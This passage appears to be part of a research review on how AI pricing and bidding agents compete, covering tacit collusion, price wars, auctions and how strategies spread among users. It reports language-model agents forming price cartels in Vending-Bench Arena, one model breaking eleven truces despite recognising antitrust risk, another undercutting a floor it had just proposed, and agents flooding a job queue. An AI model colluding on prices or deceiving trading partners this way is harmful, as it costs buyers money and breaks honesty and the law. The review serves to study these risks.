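To test whether fear of a price war contributed, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by nearly the same amount. This is strong evidence that the written plans have a small effect on prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, though 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

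The retaliation was weak. Under the prompt that produced the higher prices, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round, and by about 2 cents in total as the effect faded. Near the monopoly price, rivals would have to match a small cut in full to make it unprofitable for a patient seller. Fish and colleagues read the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but on these figures retaliation was a smaller threat than the agents' plans suggest. However, the estimate averages over ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might have provoked a much stronger response.

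Pairs of agents running the newer GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level. In February 2026, they settled at an average price of 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Their profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.43.

Telling GPT-4 agents that early profit is better than late profit made no difference to prices. Keppo and colleagues told agents running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to ignore the future entirely, and their prices fell to the competitive level. These findings are compatible because two sellers need a discount factor (γ) of only about 0.39 to keep prices high. A mild preference for early profit therefore shouldn't matter, but an agent with a γ of 0 gives no weight to future retaliation.

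### When the sellers differ

Competing shops are unlikely to use the same model with the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues changed one of these at a time, with ten runs per condition. Two patient DeepSeek agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one agent ignored future profits, and to 7% when both were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices. When a language model competed with a Q-learning algorithm, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level and never settled. Replacing one agent with a smaller model made almost no difference, because the smaller model came to follow the larger one's prices.

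The researchers also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. But they measure every lift against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as more sellers join. The last column of the table corrects for this, using the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Lift as reported | Lift after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
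| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not end it. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. With five sellers, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest final price averaged 15% above the competitive level.

Sellers may still be colluding when prices fall. In a smaller test with GPT-5 Mini, two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92, and drove many buyers away. When one of the two ignored the future, the average fell to 2.00. If both sellers in each pair had charged the average price, the collusion index would have been 0.14 for the patient pair and 0.96 for the mixed pair, and the lower prices would have helped buyers and sellers by similar amounts.

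Lee compared four inexpensive models, all set to minimum reasoning, in four-seller markets that ran for 200 rounds. The table's first two columns of figures come from markets where all four sellers used the same model. The last two cover all of Lee's markets and show how often an agent cut its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it.

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Answered with a cut, rounds 2–30 | Answered with a cut, rounds 31–200 |
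|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 23% | 30% |

DeepSeek Flash retaliated most, but prices in its markets ended closest to competitive levels. Claude and Gemini agents colluded more but seldom answered an undercut once prices had settled. This suggests that retaliation was not what held prices up, but the comparison covers only four models. The direction of cause is also unclear, because answering every price cut with another itself drives prices down.

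Habit seems to explain the stable prices in the Claude and Gemini markets better than deterrence does. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for up to 30 rounds and mostly stayed where they stopped. After that, Claude agents changed their price in only 3% of rounds. If all sellers charge 1.91, the demand formula implies that one of them could raise its profit by about half, for at least one round, by cutting to 1.55. The agents did not make such cuts, so it is unknown whether a price war would have followed.

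Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The particular combination seemed to matter more. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, the highest index, while one agent of each kind reached only 0.02. Lee suggests that Gemini agents raise a market's price because their own prices start and stop high. But in markets shared with DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged about 1.85, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and took more of the profit. A small, steady undercut can therefore last a long time without starting a price war.

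The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, where buyers all choose the cheapest seller, language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every round. In another set-up, the agents saw a summary and chose a set of prices and a probability for each, which the software used for the next 25 or 50 rounds. These agents moved towards competitive prices when they played against copies of themselves. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

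When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a very high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent would briefly cut its price to win customers, then raise it again. They call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". A snapshot during one of these cuts could look like a price war, even though both agents kept their prices above cost.

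### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Lee recounts, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software simply found a better price for its own station, a single adopter should have gained too. The result suggests that the higher margins came from the two programs responding to each other.

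The station data don't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had merely stopped trying them. Station owners chose when to adopt the software, so the places where both owners adopted it may have differed in other ways. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing software. A seller that can answer any cut within minutes gives slower rivals little reason to make one, so the threat may deter cuts even if no one carries it out.

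Companies are starting to use language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data.

### Agreements made and broken

The agents in most of these experiments could communicate only through prices. When Anthropic gave its pricing agents a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had agreed on minimum prices. Agents that lost the channel matched prices through a public board, but this behavior is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete, so the matching is evidence of collusion only if the prices were high, and Anthropic doesn't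 report price levels.

Sellers can also avoid a price war by dividing the market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could each make two products. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another, so they can make explicit agreements and break them. Claude World reports that in an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel with prices of $2.50 and $3.00.

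Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared with Opus 4.8 therefore goes too far about collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five later Arena runs, only Claude Fable 5 started price collusion, while Opus 4.8 went along with it and GPT-5.5 never joined in.

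In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks from vending machines. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest. The incentive to undercut depends on how buyers choose. In Lee's market, a one-cent cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only about 2%, but where everyone buys from the cheapest machine, the same cut captures every sale.

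TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and splitting up the products. Its rivals probably forgave it several times, because an agent that nobody trusts after one betrayal has few truces left to break. A short punishment lets sellers return to high prices, but it also means that a seller loses less by breaking the next truce.

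Breaking more truces did not lead to first place. TechFeed reports that in the Arena round of 24 July, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports confuse these results with those of Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs its business without rival models. Epoch AI explains that the Vending-Bench 2 score is an average of five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished highest in the competition with a balance of $11,182, but that figure is its average on Vending-Bench 2.

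### When a war breaks out

Price wars were uncommon in Lee's experiment. Only 7 of its 220 markets ended with prices below cost, and all 7 included GPT-5 Nano, whose agents gradually followed their rivals' prices without calculating profits. Profits ended near the monopoly level in 99 markets and showed a smaller collusive gain in 39. In another 29, prices ended well above the monopoly level, which hurt buyers and sellers alike. In the remaining 46, profits ended near or below the competitive level while prices stayed in a normal range.

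The clearest price wars among the other models were between DeepSeek agents. In half of the markets where all four sellers used DeepSeek Flash, the sellers repeatedly undercut each other by one cent until prices fell to between 1.21 and 1.43, around the competitive price of 1.33. Such a war leaves sellers about as well off as they would be in ordinary self-interested competition, so it looks destructive only when compared with the cartel they might have formed instead.

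Two GPT-5 Mini agents told to ignore the future charged an average of 1.05, barely above cost. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit. Either could have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising its price to about 1.33, so self-interest can't explain the price war. They weren't punishing each other either, since punishment could raise profits only in later rounds. They apparently took "care only about this round" to mean "be as cheap as possible".

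Price wars are therefore most likely when at least one agent ignores the future or misjudges its own profit, or when agents keep testing small price cuts and their rivals keep responding. Patient agents tend to avoid a war when they can see one another's prices, start high and soon stop experimenting. Letting agents talk makes an agreement easier to reach but also gives a cheating agent more to exploit, as Sol did with its one-cent cut. Owners who judge pricing agents by their profits have little reason to object when prices stay high, so objections will have to come from buyers.

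## Bidding wars and races to be first

Bidders in an auction push prices up, unlike sellers in a price war. Outbidding a rival isn't aggression in the sense used here, and neither is an ordinary price cut. How much the bidding wastes depends largely on who pays and where the money goes.

In a standard auction, only the winner pays. A bidder who values an item at $100 can drop out at any price without losing anything, so it has no reason to go above $100. Two such bidders will push the price to about $100 and gain almost nothing, but the seller receives the money, so nothing is lost overall.

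Suppose instead that both submit a sealed bid and both must pay it. As in the war of attrition, no fixed bid is stable. At equilibrium, each bidder picks a random amount between $0 and $100 and pays $50 on average, so together they still pay about $100. If a seller collects both bids, the rule only changes who pays. But many such contests have no seller. Agents that flood a queue with requests, for example, waste computing time whether they win or lose.

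Bidding contests are worst when there is a single prize and nobody can recover their bid. Paying is less of a problem when every bidder gets something in return. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* includes a network game in which each agent pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. Selfish bidding in that game loses at most a quarter of the value that the capacity could produce.

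### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known example in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. The table shows a bidder who is 5 cents behind and considering a bid 5 cents above the leader's. The figures in the first and third rows come from Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

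| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping | Next bid | Result if the rival then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | $0.30 | +$0.70 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | −$0.50 | $0.60 | +$0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | $1.05 | −$0.05 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | $2.05 | −$1.05 |

In the second row, the two bids already add up to more than a dollar. In the third, the bidder can no longer make a profit but can still cut its loss from 95 cents to 5. At every stage, raising costs another 10 cents and could win a dollar, so it is worthwhile if the rival is more than 10% likely to stop. Money already bid doesn't affect this calculation, so the argument for one more bid is as good at $20 as at 20 cents, and the rival can make the same argument.

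Shubik played the game at parties and wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that two rational bidders with known, equal budgets would not bid against each other. If each has $2.50 and bids rise in nickels, the first should open at $0.60 and the other should stay silent. The reasoning works backwards from the budget:

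1. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the rival cannot top it.
2. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 for another 95 cents and win a dollar. A rival who has bid less would have to add at least a dollar to do the same. Nobody gains by topping $1.55, so it is as good as a winning bid.
3. A bidder who has bid $0.60 can jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents, so $0.60 is safe for the same reason.

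With the budget b and the prize s both counted in nickels, the opening bid is the remainder of (b − 1) ÷ (s − 1), plus 1. A small change in the budget can therefore change the bid a lot. With $2.85 each, the first bidder should open at $0.95, but with $2.90 each, $0.05 is enough. To use the formula, an agent would need to know its rival's exact spending cap, which owners have good reason to keep secret.

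*Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* (Leininger, 1989) confirmed O'Neill's main conclusion for bids in fixed steps. In a more general model, however, escalation can be part of an equilibrium. The bidders start out firm, then become conciliatory and end in a "draw" at a common level of commitment.

Without budget caps, there is no final bid to reason back from. It is then an equilibrium for one bidder always to raise and the other always to stop, as *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) proves. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, describe many other equilibria. In one, after two bidders have entered, whoever is behind raises with probability

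1 − 2δ/v,

where δ is the step and v the value of the prize. For a dollar and 5-cent steps, this is 90%. The rival then stops 10% of the time, which makes raising exactly break even.

Once the bids stand at 5 and 10 cents, this rule leads to nine more raises on average. Total payments exceed a dollar in 39% of such contests and reach three dollars in about 5%. Ødegaard and Zheng prove that at any equilibrium, average total payments cannot exceed the value of the prize when the average includes games where nobody answers the opening bid. Shubik's remark about parties is just an anecdote, and as in the war of attrition, only regular overpayment would be good evidence that bidders are irrational.

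Spite is another possible cause of escalation. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) analyses a bidder who values the rival's loss as well as its own profit. If the rival follows O'Neill's strategy and doesn't suspect spite, a strongly spiteful bidder can usually make the rival spend most of its budget and still win the dollar itself. In a later paper, *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues), each bidder knows how spiteful the other is. If both care at least as much about the rival's loss as about their own profit, one ends up bidding its whole budget and the other a dollar less. With budgets of $2.50 each, they pay $4.00 between them for a dollar. A mildly spiteful bidder facing a strongly spiteful one usually does best never to bid, so an owner could gain from having an agent that is known to be spiteful.

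### People against bidding agents

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a live bidding experiment with 1,395 people. Pairs competed for 100 points in each of 30 rounds, and both sides paid their final bids whether they won or lost. Some people faced another person, while others faced a small neural network trained on earlier human bids.

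The typical pair's winning bid averaged 50 points. The losing bid is at least 5 points lower, so on average these pairs spent no more than the prize was worth. But 14.2% of pairs had an average winning bid above 100. Facing a machine instead of another person lowered the median winning bid by about 9 points. It also lowered the share of pairs in which both sides finished with a profit, from 14.9% to 5.1%. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns winning with low bids, which pairs with a machine seldom did.

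The machines' design may explain part of this. They never gave up when they were only one step behind, so a person who was just ahead had to raise again to win. They had also learned from 206 pairs of people, and both members made a profit in only 28 of those pairs. The machines' failure to form truces is weak evidence about language models, which the experiment did not test.

People's bids also depended on what they were told about their opponent, regardless of whom they actually faced. The median winning bid rose by 6.7 points when they were told the opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 points when they were told it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally.

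### Sunk costs and overbidding in language models

Some escalation comes from treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency, known as escalation of commitment, in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, was shown that division's results and then split another $20 million between the two. It gave its original choice an average of $14.41 million after good results but only $4.65 million after bad ones. People in the classic version of this experiment tend instead to put more money into a failing choice when they were responsible for it.

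The result changed when two copies discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2% of cases when the copies were equals and 46.2% when one had the final say. These figures need checking because the paper gives the same two percentages as the average shares of money that went to one division. Those shares would make the overall average about 73%, but the paper reports 49%.

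In another test, the model played an executive whose career and stock options depended on a failing division, and gave that division 69% of the budget. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost error, because the executive stood to gain personally from the investment.

None of these tests had a rival bidder. A model that passes a sunk-cost test could still escalate against a stubborn opponent, because the dollar auction can trap even an agent that ignores sunk costs completely. The case for one more bid depends only on the next 10 cents and the chance that the rival stops.

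In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), four players bid against each other for animal cards and score points for complete sets. The study ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models at low reasoning effort and three simple hand-written programs. It lists overbidding as a recurring failure, but uses the term to mean bidding more money than the player has. Even the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did this in only 1.2% of auctions.

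More strikingly, about three-quarters of the bids by DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano were raises made when nobody else had bid. In one auction, DeepSeek went from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no competitor. Müller and Müller are rightly cautious about calling this a mistake, since the hand-written programs also did it in 59–67% of their bids, and two of those programs beat most of the language models.

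The evidence of poor bidding is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which finished last. Its bids averaged two and a half times the basic value of a complete set, and it earned 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. Losers pay nothing in these auctions and the winner normally pays the player who is selling, so the model's overbidding transferred coins to its rivals rather than wasting them.

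Agents can also give up too easily. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models competed for sales in a repeated auction. The paper lists bidding down to cost and giving up among their failures.

### Bidders who stop competing

Repeated auctions can also push bids well below the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning algorithms bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each. Bids came in steps of 0.05, so the competitive bid was 0.95. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the algorithms learned to bid competitively. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, they ended up bidding 0.24 on average. At that price, each would earn about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 at the competitive bid.

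The winner's incentives explain the difference. Suppose both algorithms bid 0.20 and one tries 0.60. In a first-price auction, it gradually learns that 0.25 would also win and cost less, so it lowers its bid and the two can settle at low bids again. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.60, so it has no incentive to lower its bid.

The algorithms kept no record of earlier auctions beyond a running estimate of what each bid was worth, so they could not have been punishing each other. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the algorithms the lowest bid that would have won, bidding became competitive. An algorithm could detect from this information that its old low bid would now lose every time. Adding a third bidder raised first-price bids but did not make them fully competitive.

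*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that this finding rests entirely on Q-learning, whereas the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms solve the different problem of spreading a fixed budget over many auctions. The Q-learning experiment shows that low bids can arise without any agreement between bidders, but it may not predict which auction format works better on a real platform.

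Language models can also hold back in auctions. In a Dutch auction, the price moves until somebody accepts it. Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied repeated auctions in which language models chose when to accept payouts posted by a platform and could not communicate with each other. They obtained payouts above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but payouts fell to the competitive level when there were more.

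The trade-off is the same as for sellers tempted to undercut. If N bidders win equally often, one that keeps waiting for a high payout gets 1/N of the gain per round, while one that accepts early takes nearly the whole gain once but ends everyone's profits for good. Waiting is worthwhile only if

γ ≥ 1 − 1/N,

where γ is the weight on the next round. This is 0.5 for two bidders and 0.9 for ten. Some models seemed to coordinate on an obvious moment to accept, while others simply waited patiently.

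Attempts at collusion can also backfire. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* reports on markets where five buyers and five sellers all made offers, mostly using GPT-4.1. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades implied (out of 150) |
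|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers could not message each other | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Sellers could message each other | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages, plus pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |

The last column is a rough estimate, total profit divided by average profit per trade. Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices and coordinated more, but they seem to have sold much less. The profit figures vary so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance. Still, if every possible trade had happened at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500. The sellers were trying to collude, but the result looks more like a series of impasses, and each missed trade cost the two sides $20.

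In the message, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if margins were too low. Selling a few units at a very high price was therefore a reasonable response, even though it earned the company less.

### Races for speed

When a resource goes to whichever agent reaches it first, agents compete by spending on speed. An agent that is even slightly slower than a rival gets nothing and cannot recover what it spent. Such a race is therefore like an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay their bids.

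The best measurements of races to be first come from stock trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied brief price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index. A trader who spots a gap can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one for an almost certain profit. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each unit traded hardly changed. Faster trading gave firms less time to act without reducing the prize. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

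Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange records that include failed orders, so they could observe the traders who lost races as well as those who won. They found about one race per minute for each large British share. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and most were over within millionths of a second. A typical race was worth very little, but they estimated the total for the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. This is the total prize, not the amount wasted, although firms have reason to spend up to about that much to win it.

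Blockchains, which are shared public ledgers of transactions, make the bidding more visible. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder, Kell and colleagues, 2019) documented programs on the Ethereum blockchain competing to exploit price differences between exchanges. The highest bidder usually went first, so the programs repeatedly raised their fees to outbid one another within seconds. A losing program's transaction was often still processed after the opportunity had gone, and the program paid for the computing it used. This resembles a dollar auction, except that the loser paid only part of its bid.

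The failed transactions wasted capacity, but most of the fees were not wasted because they went to the operators who processed transactions. The problem can become much worse where attempts are cheap and bots can't see their rivals' bids, because they then send many speculative transactions. Flashbots, a research company, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such spam used over half the computing capacity of some leading networks built on Ethereum but generated less than a tenth of the fees. Anthropic's agents created a similar problem when they flooded their job queue.

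People wrote most of these trading bots by hand to exploit a particular rule, so the bots' behaviour shows what the rules reward, not what a language model would learn or choose to do.

Language models can create a race by favouring whoever replies first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, received proposals and paid for one. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal, although they could have waited and compared offers. As a result, a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did.

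The experiment measured the reward for being first, but not whether businesses would respond by speeding up. An owner who saw such results would still have good reason to choose a faster agent over one that prepared better offers. If every business did the same, none would gain an advantage, and customers would choose among hastier offers.

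## Which strategies spread when users copy the winners

A market of AI agents can become more selfish or more cooperative without any retraining when owners switch to whichever model or instructions earn the most. The direction depends on how owners compare results, what mix of strategies they start with and how many agents interact at once.

### Two models of copying

Population biologists use the Moran process to model how a trait spreads through a small population. Each step randomly selects one member to copy, with probability proportional to payoff, and one member to adopt the copied strategy, with equal probability for everyone. If three users have earned 2, 3 and 5, the third has a 50% chance of being copied, while each has a one-third chance of being selected to adopt the copied strategy. The process ends when one strategy has taken over. If all strategies earn the same, each one's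 chance of taking over equals its starting share.

The Fermi rule is closer to how a customer might choose. User i compares results with a randomly chosen peer j and switches to j's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))).

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two payoffs, and β measures how strongly users respond to the difference between them. With β = 1, a user who earned 1 and meets a peer who earned 2 switches 73% of the time. If the payoffs were reversed, the user would still switch 27% of the time. Raising β to 4 changes these figures to 98% and 2%.

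Foster, Knight and Krapohl point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) that the Moran process does not let users refuse a strategy that would suit them badly. Under both rules, users consider what others earn but not what they would earn themselves after switching.

### Agents that meet in pairs

For *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now obsolete, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which the researchers turned into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The table shows the average scores per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the simplest prompt.

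| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggressive strategies typically opened by defecting. Cooperative and neutral ones opened by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. An aggressive agent therefore beat a cooperative one by 2.09 to 1.55, but when two cooperative agents met, each earned 3.00. An owner who checks only whether an agent beat its counterpart would keep the aggressive one, while an owner who compares earnings with other users would drop it.

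The second comparison uses the Moran process. In a population of 12 with four users of each type, where everyone plays everyone else, the payoffs in the table add up to about 22.8 for an aggressive user and 27.2 for a cooperative one. At the next step, the number of aggressive users has a 20% chance of rising by one and a 23% chance of falling by one. This small bias builds up over many steps. Aggressive strategies took over in 14 of 100 runs, cooperative ones in 53 and neutral ones in 33.

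If eight of the 12 users start out aggressive, all three types earn almost exactly 21.4, so chance decides which type spreads. Aggressive strategies took over in 66% of these runs, close to their starting share of 67%. With nine or more aggressive users, they earn the most, so cooperation is unlikely to recover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies did worse, taking over in 4% of runs from an equal start and 36% from an aggressive majority. They defected so often that they earned only about 1.4 per round against cooperative opponents.

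### Newer models, errors and aggressive majorities

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. A second paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), added four models from Chinese developers. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over under the simplest prompt. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping between cooperation and defection.

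| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
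| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| If all types earned the same | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, the newer models' cooperative and neutral strategies usually won, even from a minority. Errors removed much of this advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because an opponent can't tell an accident from an attempt to exploit it. Their payoffs suggest a simpler cause, that errors make cooperative agents retaliate against each other. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the payoff between two cooperative agents fell from 2.99 to 2.07, while an aggressive agent's payoff against a cooperative one barely changed (1.42 to 1.45). When every type earns about the same, chance decides the winner and takeover rates move towards the starting shares. This explains most of the increase, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek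 V4 Pro ended well above the last row, so errors must have given their aggressive strategies a real advantage.

The models' country of origin mattered little. In the first column, the four newer Western models and the four Chinese ones both average 5%, and models within each group differ more than the two groups do. The prompt could matter more than the developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure for an equal start rose from 2% to 24% when the prompt described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, instead of using game-theory terms.

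These figures are less precise than 500 runs might suggest, because every run under a given prompt used the same 75 strategies. A new set written by the same model could perform differently. The model that converted the written strategies into code may also have affected the results. Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini convert all the Chinese models' strategies, then had another model reconvert about a tenth of them, and concludes that the aggressive results don't depend on the converter. But DeepSeek's figure rose from 9% to 13% after this partial reconversion, and reconverting everything might have moved it further.

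Takeovers by "aggressive" strategies also vary in how much harm they do. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose from 2% to 23%, but the rewritten strategies did better largely because they cooperated more. Two of them earned 2.43 each per round when they met, compared with 1.00 for the originals, so a population that they took over would lose much less. Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless treats the increase in takeovers as a warning about self-criticism.

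### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the later study by Willis and colleagues, examined groups of agents rather than pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The instructions used everyday words such as "prosocial" or "opportunistic", and none asked the models to harm others.

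The first game was the public goods game, in which contributions double and everyone shares the result. In the second, the collective risk dilemma, each player either keeps one unit or spends it to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2. In the third, players harvest a shared stock, such as a fishery, either lightly or heavily. Each player gets 2 per round and the stock recovers fully if everyone harvests lightly, but if everyone harvests heavily, each gets 4 once and nothing is left.

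The simulation had 512 users, whose strategies played in random groups of four or 64. After each set of games, users compared payoffs with a random peer under the Fermi rule, with β = 1, and sometimes copied the peer's model and attitude. A user's model and attitude also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs per condition. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

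| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish users became the great majority in every game, and most of the possible benefit disappeared. The 23% in the collective risk dilemma is slightly below the score of about 24% that a group of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed, so the few contributions players made were wasted.

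In that game, copying can also end cooperation that self-interest would sustain. If exactly half the group contributes, a contributor earns 2 and a free rider earns 3. A contributor who copies the free rider brings the group below the threshold and earns 1, so a user who worked out the consequences would keep contributing. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that, in games where free riders earn more than contributors, copying others based on their payoffs limits how common cooperation can be. Users who examine their own options instead can exceed that limit.

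### Why tit-for-tat fails in a crowd

In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating with a cheat punishes only the cheat. In the large-group games, players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated. If one player in a 64-player public goods game stops contributing in order to punish a free rider, the free rider and the 62 other players each lose about 0.03 per round. Some of those 62 may then stop contributing too.

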